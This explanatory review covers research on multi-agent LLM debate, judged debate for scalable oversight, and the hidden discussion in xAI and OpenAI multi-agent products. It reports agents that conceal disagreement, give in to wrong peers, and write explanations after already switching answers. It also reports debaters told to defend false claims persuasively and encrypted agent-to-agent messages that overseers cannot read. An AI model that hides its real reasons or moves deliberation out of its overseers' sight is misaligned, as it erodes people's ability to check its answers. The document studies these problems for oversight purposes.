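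The study used only facts that a model could complete correctly step by step, which made up 3% to 9% of the collection. The questions covered capitals and other facts, such as the country of a person's birth city. The capital example illustrates the method but is not typical of the cases in which agents gave in, since three of the four models never gave in on questions about capitals.

The table gives results with three peers. In the hidden condition, the words "(answer submitted)" replaced the agent's own earlier answer.

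| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Gave in, own answer hidden | Trace score, visible | Trace score, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The trace scores cover only agents that gave in. When these agents could see their earlier answers, those from three of the four models kept a trace of the original fact, while Llama's kept almost none. When the answers were hidden, the trace appeared in all four models. The trace therefore doesn't depend on the agent rereading its earlier answer, because the model can work out the fact again from the question.

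When its earlier answer was hidden, Qwen3.5-4B gave in eleven times as often, which suggests that it had resisted mainly because that answer was in the prompt. A debate designer who shortens prompts by leaving out agents' earlier answers could unknowingly make some models far more likely to give in.

How often agents gave in also depended on the peers' argument. When the peers stated a wrong country along with the wrong capital, between 8% and 97% of agents gave in, depending on the model, compared with 0% to 24% when the peers stated the right country and a wrong capital. Agents seem to resist an error more easily when it contradicts a fact already in the conversation.

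Ni and Zou then tested whether the retained fact could still affect the answer. In agents that had given in, they pushed the internal activity towards the original fact. The original answer became the most likely continuation in 41% of tests with Qwen3.5-4B and 19% with Qwen3.6-27B. A push towards an unrelated fact had this effect in 8% and 9% of tests, respectively. In Gemma and Llama, pushing towards the original fact made no difference. They call this test exploratory because they chose the best strength of push after seeing the results.

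### Why a represented premise is not a belief

A model that reads a question about the Sagrada Família may work out "Spain" just to process the question, which doesn't commit it to Madrid as the answer. Agents that gave in also carried a trace of the fact behind their peers' answer, which had not been stated either. That trace scored 0.40 in Qwen3.5-4B, 0.21 in Gemma and 0.16 in Qwen3.6-27B. Treating every trace as a belief would therefore imply that these agents, on average, believed both sides.

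The absence of a trace is also poor evidence that an agent has changed its mind. In one control, a coordinator ordered agents to give a particular wrong answer whatever they believed. They nearly always obeyed, which doesn't show that they were persuaded, yet the trace of the original fact fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the other models. This may be because an agent that already knows what to write doesn't work out the answer.

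Ni and Zou first tried to read an agent's preferred answer directly, using multiple-choice letters. When a coordinator told agents which letter to report, the method ranked the agent's own preferred letter first in none of 1,000 cases. It could not detect a disagreement that the researchers knew was there, so they turned to unstated facts. They also planned an extension to facts about people, but it failed preliminary checks and they never ran it.

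The internal readings did not improve group decisions either. In free debates among three copies of each model, Ni and Zou compared a vote over the agents' stated answers with a vote over the answers that ranked highest internally. After the first exchange, the stated answers did at least as well in all four models, for example 78% against 70% with Qwen3.6-27B. The internal vote did better only in Qwen3.6-27B's later rounds, when many agents switched to answers that no other agent had given. The researchers could not explain why the agents switched.

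In the free debates, the original fact scored 0.20 among 29 Llama agents that had dropped a right answer for another agent's wrong one, even with their earlier answers visible. Llama's near-zero result in the scripted debates may therefore be partly due to the peers all repeating the same sentence.

### Letting agents interrupt

If agents tend to give in once a wrong answer is established, letting them object sooner might help. *Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate* (Kimura, Fukuda and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three Llama-3.1-8B agents on 1,000 MMLU questions. A program revealed each speaker's message one sentence at a time. After every sentence, the other agents privately recorded their current answers and rated the urgency of speaking from 0 to 9. If any agents requested an interruption, the one with the highest rating took over, and the program discarded the rest of the original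 message.

Agents were prompted to raise their urgency if they could correct an error, if little of the shared 500-token allowance remained, or if they disagreed with the apparent majority. In effect, this gave dissenting agents priority. Kimura and colleagues compared the format with two others in which speakers always finished, one with a fixed speaking order and one that chose speakers by urgency.

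The experiment used questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time, and assigned each agent one of the model's stored answers. If the agents had voted immediately, the result would always have been right when one agent started with a wrong answer and always wrong when two did.

| Starting answers | Immediate vote | Fixed order | Order by urgency | With interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
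| One wrong, two right | 100% | 68.7% | 73.8% | 79.2% |
| Two wrong, one right | 0% | 37.2% | 43.7% | 49.5% |

Discussion with interruptions was the most accurate of the three formats in both cases. But when one agent began wrong, the agents still missed the right answer on about a fifth of the questions, all of which a vote would have answered correctly. When two began wrong, they reached the right answer on about half of the questions, all of which a vote would have answered incorrectly. If the two cases were equally common, a vote would be right 50% of the time, fixed-order discussion 53%, discussion ordered by urgency 59% and discussion with interruptions 64%.

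Interruptions improved another agent's answer about twice as often as they made it worse (15.2% against 7.1% when two agents were wrong at the start). They worked best early in the discussion. Towards the end, wrong agents that interrupted were sometimes more persuasive than right ones.

The comparison with fixed order is somewhat generous, because the agents with wrong answers always spoke first in that format. The formats also had equal allowances only for public text. Writing a private assessment after every sentence takes much more computation, and Kimura and colleagues did not measure the difference. Live Science's *Scientists made AI agents ruder* attributes the improvement partly to the agents' assigned personalities, but the experiment did not test personalities, and the researchers list doing so as future work.

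In this design, the final vote counts the answers in the agents' private assessments, so an agent that never voiced its disagreement could still vote against the others.

### Agreement that readers of a transcript can misjudge

Unstated disagreement is only one reason a full transcript can make agreement look stronger than it is. Even if three agents would all repeat their shared answer in private, their opinions may not be independent.

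Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured how much debate reduces agents' independence. Using three small open models, they compared three debating agents with three that revised alone for the same number of rounds. They expressed the result using the effective sample size formula that Kohli had used for panels of different models. On questions where the agents had disagreed at first, three debating agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents revising alone.

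In longer debates, 94% to 99% of the groups that started out divided became unanimous, compared with about 36% of the groups whose agents revised alone. In three-round debates, accuracy was at most 1.2 points higher than with a vote over the first answers, and unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common than among agents revising alone. When a group split two to one and later became unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

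The reasons in a transcript can also mislead. Batra and colleagues stopped agents just after they had read the others' messages and made them answer before writing any reasoning. Among agents that went on to change their answer in debate, 48.5% to 65.4% already gave the new answer at that point, depending on the model. Among agents that changed their answer while revising alone, the range was 12.6% to 35.4%. In many cases, agents had already changed their answer before they wrote an explanation for the change.

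In Qwen3.5-9B, however, the reasoning in other agents' messages had about twice as much influence as their bare answers. A user can therefore learn something from what an agent read before it switched, but has more reason to be cautious about the agent's own account of why it switched.

A transcript can also hide agreement with a mistake. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) set up ten-agent discussions in which up to three agents kept repeating a false answer. When three agents did this, the others gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. In one discussion about where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born, an agent privately gave the false answer, Orchies. In the chat, it only remarked that many others had come across Amsterdam, the right answer, and asked about the discrepancy.

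This is the opposite of withheld dissent, perhaps because the setting differed. Here a persistent minority repeated a claim, and agents could chat without committing to an answer, whereas agents in a debate must give one each round. The researchers also told agents to draw on the discussion when answering the private question, so some may have been summarising it. Yet when the researchers asked for the agents' own view, 86.4% of the false answers stayed the same. Agents that kept the true answer rejected the false claim in only 61.9% of their turns.

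Huang and colleagues recommend recording each agent's private answer every round. An interface could then show where an agent's statement differs from its private answer, although the private answers would still reflect everything the agents had read. First-round answers, which most debate systems already have, are given before the agents read each other's. An interface that reports that all three agents agree would be more informative if it also showed that they started out split two to one and had read each other's answers.

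## Two models argue opposite sides before a judge

In the debates described so far, agents could change their answers, and they often gave up right ones. Judged debate prevents this because each agent has to defend its assigned answer to the end. It also removes the synthesizer, so the person reads the disagreement directly and decides which side is right.

Carro and colleagues tested how well people and models do this in a study accepted at NeurIPS 2026, a major machine learning conference. They analysed answers from 507 participants and over 75,000 judgments from models.

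### A hundred pairs of claims

The debates covered ten technologies and scientific developments that most people know little about, including quantum computers, supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. For each one, Carro and colleagues wrote ten pairs of specific claims, with one true and one false claim in each pair. One true claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false claim paired with it was that the government funded exploratory research into such flights and then abandoned them as unviable.

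Two instances of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two claims over three rounds. In each round, both wrote up to 100 words without seeing the other's message for that round. Both had instructions to win and never concede. In the supersonic debate, one debater cited Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976, and the 1973 American ban. The other argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

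Each participant chose between the two claims, read one debate about them and chose again. They rated their confidence both times and were told not to look anything up.

A comparison group took part in consultancy, a procedure that Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single agent argues for an assigned answer while the judge asks it questions. The answer is wrong about half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position. But chatbots aren't usually instructed to defend a wrong answer half the time, so Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, consider consultancy a weak baseline that debate should beat easily.

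### Why participants started below chance

The participants who read debates started at 41.3% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing between two claims. This follows from how Carro and colleagues chose the sample. They first asked each participant a general question, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly equal by removing surplus responses at random.

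The researchers wrote each false claim to fit the false general belief, so someone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist will tend to prefer the claim about abandoned research. Among the debate readers, 61.7% of the 47 people with true general beliefs were right at first, compared with 20.0% of the 45 with false ones, for a total of 38 right answers out of 92.

The balance between right and wrong starting answers lets the experiment measure changes in both directions. If nearly everyone had started out right, or nearly everyone wrong, accuracy could have moved much in only one direction. However, a group that starts at 41.3% accuracy can improve without learning anything, because participants who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would have reached about 50%.

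### Who changed their minds

The numbers of people who switched in each direction help to rule this out:

| What participants saw | People | Right before | Right after | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 |

If readers changed their answers at random, the rates in the last two columns would be similar. Debate readers corrected 35% of wrong answers and gave up only 11% of right ones, so the arguments helped them tell the two claims apart. Consultancy readers corrected 41% of wrong answers but gave up 44% of right ones, so they were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. Their average confidence still rose from 57.4 to 73.4 out of 100, more than the debate readers' did (58.2 to 67.9).

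Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (61.4% to 60.0%). Many judges still changed their answers under consultancy, in both directions. When the consultant argued against a wrong answer, 74.7% of judges switched to the right one, but when it argued against a right answer, 50.7% abandoned it.

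Carro and colleagues' evidence for a difference between debate and consultancy is weaker than their evidence for the change within the debate group. The groups were so small that the nine-point gap in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. Debate readers also had up to 600 words of argument to read, compared with up to 300 for consultancy readers.

Two other groups in the study read debates before discussing them, so their answers after reading but before discussion provide a further check. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group of 127 people and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, of 105. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, it rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This ten-point gain is probably a better estimate than the 16 points in the first group. Random switching can't explain it, because the combined accuracy started close to 50%.

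Final accuracy is still modest, since about four in ten readers chose the false claim after seeing the case against it. In the first group, people with false general beliefs more than doubled their accuracy, but only to 44.4%.

Another group of 89 people read a debate and then answered a question on another claim about the same technology. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the first question. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the result is not statistically distinguishable from guessing.

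Readers' confidence after a debate gave some indication of which of them were right. Of those who were at least 75% confident, 74.0% had chosen the true claim.

### Votes and discussions among readers

The best human result came from voting. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted each vote by the person's stated confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With an ordinary majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%.

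The researchers formed the 72 groups afterwards from answers that participants had given alone. The weighted vote beat the ordinary one by only two groups. The score is also close to what Condorcet's theorem predicts. If three independent readers are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 64.8% of the time.

Discussing the debate did not significantly improve people's accuracy. In one condition, groups of two to four people chatted online for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. In another condition, each person discussed the debate with two language models, one arguing for each claim. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Confidence rose again.

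### When the judge is a model

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight models. The table shows the five commercial ones, judging without any assigned belief:

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 2 of 168 | 13 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0 of 184 | 6 of 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 11 of 180 | 10 of 16 |
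| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 11 of 171 | 8 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.95% | 17 of 162 | 5 of 28 |

Only GPT-5.2's change is statistically significant. The relevant facts were probably in these models' training data, so most of their first answers were right and debate had few errors to correct.

This makes the contrast with people harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 gave up right answers at the same rate as the first group of debate readers, about one in ten. If it had also corrected wrong answers at their rate of 35%, it would have gained about ten right answers and lost 17, so its accuracy would still have fallen. Part of the difference between human and model judges therefore comes from what they knew at the start. Knowledge isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 started at almost the same accuracy as Claude Sonnet 4 but hardly ever gave up a right answer.

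The three small open models all lost accuracy. Gemma-3-4B fell significantly, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8% and Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6%, but neither drop was significant. Much of the loss came from the order of the arguments, because these judges were largely choosing whichever side they read first. Every debate appeared in two versions, one with the true side first and one with it second. After a debate, Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the true side came first and 27.3% when it came second. For Llama, the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%.

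Carro and colleagues added a general belief, either true or false, to each judge's prompt to make the models' starting point more like people's. Accuracy before the debate then fell to about 50%. After the debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while the other three commercial models barely changed.

Claude Sonnet 4's overall score changed little, but the results differed between judges assigned a true belief and those assigned a false one. After a debate, scores rose from 91.4% to 93.4% for judges with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for those with a false belief. After consultancy, the first group fell from 92% to 75% and the second rose from 11% to 21%. Both groups seem to have used the debate to support the belief in their prompts, but to have been swayed when only one side spoke.

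However, an assigned belief is a poor substitute for a real one. The judges had instructions to answer from the assigned perspective and ignore their general knowledge, but also to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. A judge that kept a false answer may have been unconvinced, or may have been following the first part of the instructions. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

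### Panels of model judges

The researchers also had judges with assigned beliefs discuss the debates in panels. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy was 44.0%, down from 49.0% for the majority view before the discussion. Most of the loss came from panels in which two of the three judges had a true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

Much of the five-point fall could be due to the scoring rule. The 4.1% of panels that failed to agree counted as wrong, even if most of their judges had been right before the discussion. When the judges didn't have to agree, discussion left their accuracy almost unchanged, at 50.5% before and 50.0% after.

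Discussion helped mixed panels of seven, whose judges ran on five different models. Their accuracy rose from 58.3% after the debate to 64.3% after the discussion, while judges in uniform panels of the same size fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so it is unclear what produced the gain. Assigning false beliefs to judges worked least well in mixed panels, and the discussion may have helped some judges return to what they already knew. Carro and colleagues did not test a vote among mixed judges, but in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, voting provided most of the benefit of mixing models.

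### Debaters who know what the judge does not

Earlier experiments reported much larger gains when debaters had information that the judge lacked. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, typically about 7,000 tokens long, but the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the debate. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked quotations that matched the text so the judge knew they were real.

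| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues gave debate and consultancy the same 900-word limit, so debate's advantage doesn't come from a longer text. Their human judges were also better prepared than Carro and colleagues' participants. Khan and colleagues' judges had received training, and the researchers kept 21 of the original 30, based partly on the quality of their explanations.

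In this setting, a debate supplies evidence that the judge cannot get otherwise. Carro and colleagues think this is why Khan and colleagues' model judges improved and their own mostly did not. It is easier to inform a judge that has no information about a story than to change the answer of one that already has one.

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks, with and without information hidden from the judge. The debaters were Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were the same model or a weaker one. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with debate than when answering alone. Showing the judge the article worked better than debate.

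On tasks in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where nothing was hidden from the judge, the results were inconsistent. GPT-3.5 did slightly better with a debate than without one, the difference for Gemini Pro 1.0 was not significant, and Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse. Debate still beat consultancy on every task, but its benefit over a judge answering alone depends mostly on whether the judge lacks information the debaters have.

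In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied which conditions make debate helpful when nothing is hidden. One model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a second model, the critic, agrees or disagrees. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The judge did better with the critic than with the proposer alone in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the judge tended to accept the objections on the critic's word and repeat them.

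In the successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the share of right solutions it rejected barely rose. On a programming task, a critic can offer an input that makes the program fail, and the judge can check it. Many of Carro and colleagues' claims concern historical facts, which a reader without sources can't check in this way.

Elasky and colleagues found no measurable benefit from further rounds of argument, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. Most of the benefit of judged debate therefore seems to come from seeing an objection once, so the shortness of Carro and colleagues' debates is less of a concern. But these debaters weren't trained to debate, and trained debaters might make better use of later rounds.

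### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

Irving and colleagues' proposal depends on the true side having an advantage in debate. An experiment with two copies of one model tests this fairly directly, because the debaters are equally skilled and the judge's accuracy is how often the true side wins. The true side won 58.6% of the time when Carro and colleagues' 324 readers judged. This is a small advantage, although about half the readers began with a belief that favoured the false side. The true side won 88% of the time when Khan and colleagues' human participants judged.

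Khan and colleagues measured the advantage with Elo ratings, a system from chess. If one debater's rating is d points higher than the other's, its expected chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal ratings give a win rate of 50%. By this formula, a win rate of 58.6% corresponds to a rating lead of about 60 points, and 88% to about 350. These leads also reflect what the judges already knew, so they don't measure only how persuasive the truth is.

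Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 debaters and rated each one separately for arguing right and wrong answers. Debaters had higher ratings when they argued for the right answer, and the gap was larger for more persuasive debaters. More persuasive consultants, who argue without an opponent, made judges less accurate. Having an opponent therefore seems to make a model's persuasiveness helpful to judges instead of harmful.

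Kenton and colleagues only partly confirmed this. All five of their debaters did better when arguing for the right answer, but on tasks where no text was hidden from the judge, the advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's skill. Carro and colleagues used a single debater model, so their study can't show whether a more persuasive one would help people or mislead them.

Without an opponent, a model may persuade people of false claims as easily as true ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer reasoning questions and then discuss some of them with GPT-4.5. In the last conversation of the first experiment, the model always argued against the student's answer. It changed the student's mind in 82% of cases when its claim was false and 76% when it was true, but the difference was not significant.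 The truth had an advantage only when students were already very confident in their answer. Irving and colleagues' condition concerns an opponent who can refute the lie, so this result doesn't contradict them.

Carro and colleagues see a possible challenge to the condition in their panels of judges. In uniform panels of three, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. This suggests that wrong answers were more persuasive, but the difference was not significant in panels of three and was reversed in mixed panels. The judges were also discussing the case under assigned beliefs, and none was asked to expose a falsehood, so the result is better evidence of how agents follow a majority than of whether lies survive a debate.

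Debate might also favor the true answer less when the debaters are better liars. Developers train chatbots to be honest, so a chatbot assigned a false claim may argue badly for it. Michael and colleagues compared people and models in these roles. When human experts argued, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, and dishonest human consultants deceived the judge in 40% of cases. With AI systems in the same roles, judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after consultancy. The AI consultants misled judges less often, partly because they were much worse at defending wrong answers.

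Verified evidence probably matters as well. Khan and colleagues expect that without quotations marked as verified, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right. Carro and colleagues' readers had no such quotations, so to accept the argument about Concorde, they had to trust the debater or already know that the aircraft had carried passengers.

### A disagreement made to order

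A judged debate shows people more disagreement than most multi-agent systems do, but the disagreement may not be genuine. Carro and colleagues' prompts told each debater to keep to its position "even if it conflicts with your prior knowledge". Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 might well have given the same answer if asked directly. The transcript gives a short case for each side but does not show whether the model is uncertain. A reader would be wrong to take the debate over supersonic flight as a sign that experts disagree.

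Kenton and colleagues also studied a more natural arrangement called open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer the model would give anyway and the other has to oppose it. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the model argues for its own answer without an opponent. Judges who heard an opponent caught wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected right answers somewhat more often.

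Whether adding an opponent makes judges more accurate overall depends on how often the model is right. Suppose an opponent led judges to reject an extra 20% of the model's wrong answers but also an extra 5% of its right ones. If the model were right on 84% of questions, as Kenton and colleagues' debater was on tasks with no hidden text, judges would gain 3.2 correct judgments per 100 questions and lose 4.2. If it were right on only 60%, they would gain 8 and lose 3.

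## Grok 4.20: a team of agents whose discussion is encrypted

Customers of Grok 4.20 Multi-agent can't read both sides and choose between them, as readers of a judged debate can. They see only the answer, because the company encrypts what most of its agents wrote while producing it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released the product to software developers in March 2026, according to xAI's *Release Notes*. SpaceX had bought xAI the month before, and Musk has since folded it into SpaceX as SpaceXAI, as CNA's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* reported. Much of the developer documentation still uses the name xAI.

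### One question, up to 16 agents

The fullest official account is xAI's documentation page *Multi Agent*, last updated on November 24, 2026. A developer sends a question and chooses a team of 4 or 16 agents. The agents discuss the question, and each can specialise in one part of the work, such as searching the web or analysing data. A leader agent then combines their findings and writes the answer. xAI suggests 4 agents for a focused question, such as how two internet protocols differ, and 16 for a broad one, such as a comparison of three programming languages.

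xAI doesn't explain how the discussion works. The documentation gives no number of rounds and doesn't specify whether the agents answer separately first, whether each reads all the others' messages, or what the leader does when they conflict. If the agents specialise, some of them may never answer the whole question. It is therefore unclear how closely the product resembles the multi-agent debates in the experiments, although news coverage often describes the agents as arguing.

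The developer gets back the leader's final response and tool calls, such as its web searches. xAI encrypts the other agents' reasoning, tool calls and outputs, and normally leaves them out of the response. A developer can request this material with a setting called `use_encrypted_content`, but it arrives encrypted. The developer can then send it back to xAI with a follow-up question, so that the agents can continue from their earlier work. xAI says this arrangement is meant to keep the default response "clean and focused".

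Customers pay for all the hidden work, including the tokens the other agents read, their reasoning and their tool calls. Suppose four agents write 5,000 tokens each, including a final answer of 1,000 tokens. At Grok 4.20's launch price of $6 per million output tokens, the writing costs 12 cents, and the customer can read one twentieth of it. The response includes total usage. Sample code in an earlier version of xAI's *Multi Agent* displays a running count of reasoning tokens while the agents work, then the final response.

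### The consumer app and later releases

The rules above apply to developers who connect their own software to Grok. People who use the consumer app may see more. A guide by the software company Verdent describes a live "thinking" view that shows progress and notes from each agent. The guide is not an official source, and the notes may not be the messages that the agents exchanged.

Later releases have not given developers access to the agents' discussion. xAI released Grok 4.5 in July 2026 and Grok 4.6 in August, but its November documentation still lists Grok 4.20 as the only model that supports the multi-agent feature. In August xAI also launched Grok Bot, which NDTV's *SpaceXAI Unveils Grok Bot To Work Like A Team Of AI Agents* describes as software whose agents share details and carry out office tasks across apps and websites. Neither the release notes nor the news report mentions showing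 users where the agents disagree. Grok 4.7, the newest model in Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models*, "checks its own work", which sounds more like self-correction than debate.

### Where the 65% figure comes from

Many descriptions of Grok 4.20 include the claim that its team of agents cut hallucinations, or made-up facts, by 65%. Verdent attributes this figure to xAI and describes it as a fall from about 12% with a single model to 4.2%. Intelligibberish's *xAI's Grok 4.20 Uses Four AI Agents That Argue With Each Other* (2026) gives the same percentage but uses Grok 4.1 as the baseline.

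The numbers match an older announcement about a different model. In November 2025, VentureBeat reported that the hallucination rate had fallen from 12.09% with Grok 4 Fast to 4.22% with Grok 4.1, both in non-reasoning mode. That is a fall of 65.1%. Both were single models, and Grok 4.20 came out about three months later. When it announced Grok 4.1, xAI credited the improvement to changes in training. It had measured the rate on a sample of real questions from users looking for information.

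The 65% figure therefore very probably comes from xAI, but from a comparison that involved no discussion between agents. xAI has made no traceable statement crediting the team of agents with a 65% cut. Intelligibberish's version is also hard to reconcile with the original numbers. Grok 4.1 had already reached 4.22%, so a further 65% cut would have lowered the rate to about 1.5%.

Outside testing provides some evidence that Grok 4.20 avoids making up facts. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave it a non-hallucination rate of 78%, a record in March 2026, according to The Decoder. The test measures how often a model makes up an answer instead of responding "I don't know". The remaining 22% can't be compared with xAI's 4.22%, which came from different questions and a different definition of hallucination.

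xAI released Grok 4.20 in three versions. Two are single models, and Google Cloud's catalogue lists both as having a low hallucination rate, so the 78% that Verdent counts in favour of the multi-agent design may not be due to the team. To isolate the team's effect, a tester would have to compare it with a single Grok 4.20 model on the same questions, ideally with the same number of tokens.

### What OpenAI returns

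OpenAI offers developers a similar service, but it hides a different part of the process. In the version that OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes, a main agent creates subagents, gives them tasks and combines their results. OpenAI recommends it mainly for work that divides into independent pieces, so it is less like debate than Grok is, as xAI describes it. The agents' findings can still conflict. In one of OpenAI's examples, three agents review the same change to a program, one for correctness, one for security and one for missing tests. The prompt includes an instruction for the main agent to "Reconcile duplicate or conflicting findings".

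The developer receives each subagent's text in readable form, labelled with the agent's name. If the security reviewer found a flaw and the main agent left it out, the developer could discover the omission by comparing the two texts. A developer who used Grok for the same review would have only the leader's version. However, the sample code-review program discards everything except the main agent's final answer, so users of a developer's app may see no more than Grok's customers do.

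In one service, OpenAI encrypts the messages agents send each other, although the developer can see who sent and received each one. This service also doesn't provide summaries of the model's reasoning. In a newer service for building agents, OpenAI includes the text of messages between agents "when available" and saves each subagent's history for the developer to inspect. It warns that the live stream is not a full transcript.

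| What the developer can read | xAI, Grok 4.20 Multi-agent | OpenAI, first service | OpenAI, newer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other agents' outputs | No | Yes, labelled by agent | Yes, in saved histories |
| Messages between agents | No | Sender and recipient only | Sometimes |

Since June 2026, OpenAI's coding tool Codex has also encrypted the instructions that a main agent gives its subagents, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*. Developers who open the session history find an unreadable string where the task description used to be. One developer asked OpenAI to save a readable copy on the user's computer. OpenAI later restored readable instructions for GPT-5.5 but continued to encrypt them for the two larger GPT-5.6 models.

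### A unanimous answer looks like a contested one

The simplest objection to hiding the discussion is that users lose a clue about how far to trust the answer. Suppose that four agents answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 60% of the time:

| Split among the four | How often it occurs | How often the larger side is right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 15.5% | 83.5% |
| 3 to 1 | 49.9% | 69.2% |
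| 2 to 2 | 34.6% | No larger side |

In more than a third of cases, the agents would split evenly between two answers, and a leader with no other information would pick the right one half the time. Unless the leader mentioned the tie, the user would get the same kind of confident reply as after a unanimous vote.

The usual argument for hiding the discussion is that users have limited attention. If 16 agents wrote 1,000 words each, reading the discussion would take more than an hour, and most people who ask a chatbot a question want an answer. This is a good reason to keep the discussion out of the default view but a weaker reason to encrypt it, since an interface could put the transcript behind a button and show a count of the agents' first answers on one line.

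A count of the agents' final positions could also mislead. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that debate can make unanimous wrong answers more common, and agents sometimes conceal their dissent from each other. First answers are better evidence, but they exist only if each agent attempts the whole question before reading the others' work, and xAI doesn't reveal whether Grok's agents do. For a research report with dozens of claims, a list of the points on which agents differed would be more useful than a count.

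A customer can ask the leader to include such a list, since xAI encourages detailed instructions about what an answer should contain. But the customer can't check the list against the discussion, so they would have to rely on the leader's account.

### Objections the leader leaves out

A second concern is that the leader may drop a sound objection and no one outside xAI could find out. Designs in which one agent combines the others' answers did poorly in Choi and colleagues' tests of small models. Grok's leader is a much more capable model, so its error rate could be very different, but outsiders cannot measure it directly.

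The leader's tool calls are visible, so a customer can partly check an answer by seeing which searches the leader ran and following the sources it cites. But if another agent found a source that contradicts the answer and the leader ignored it, neither the source nor the search appears in the response.

Some questions have no single right answer. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, November 2026) points out that people can legitimately rank values differently, and warns that combining several positions into one recommendation "can conceal whose priorities prevailed". One of xAI's example prompts asks for a comparison of three electric car makers by battery technology, range, charging network and expected sales. If the user also asked which is best, one agent might favour the maker with the longest range and another the one with the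 most charging stations. The leader's choice would then depend on how it weighed the two. A driver with no charger at home might weigh them differently, but wouldn't know that the agents had disagreed.

Mirsky and colleagues want systems to treat different kinds of disagreement differently. Agents that disagree about a fact should look for more evidence, those with competing plans should deliberate, and those that represent people with conflicting interests may need to negotiate. They also criticise systems in which a vote or a judge model produces an answer without showing why it rejected the opposing claims. They propose an interface that links each claim to its evidence and lets users correct a premise and see how the conclusion changes. Other software could handle the logic, but it would depend on a language model extracting the arguments accurately from the text.

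Defenders of hidden discussion can reply that a transcript may not show why the leader chose its answer. Mirsky and colleagues themselves note that a model's written reasoning can omit factors that influenced the answer, and that people can be persuaded to accept a recommendation by a fluent explanation that doesn't give its real basis. Batra and colleagues' results suggest the same, since many of their agents switched answers before writing any reason for it. A user who read a well-argued discussion might trust the answer more than they should.

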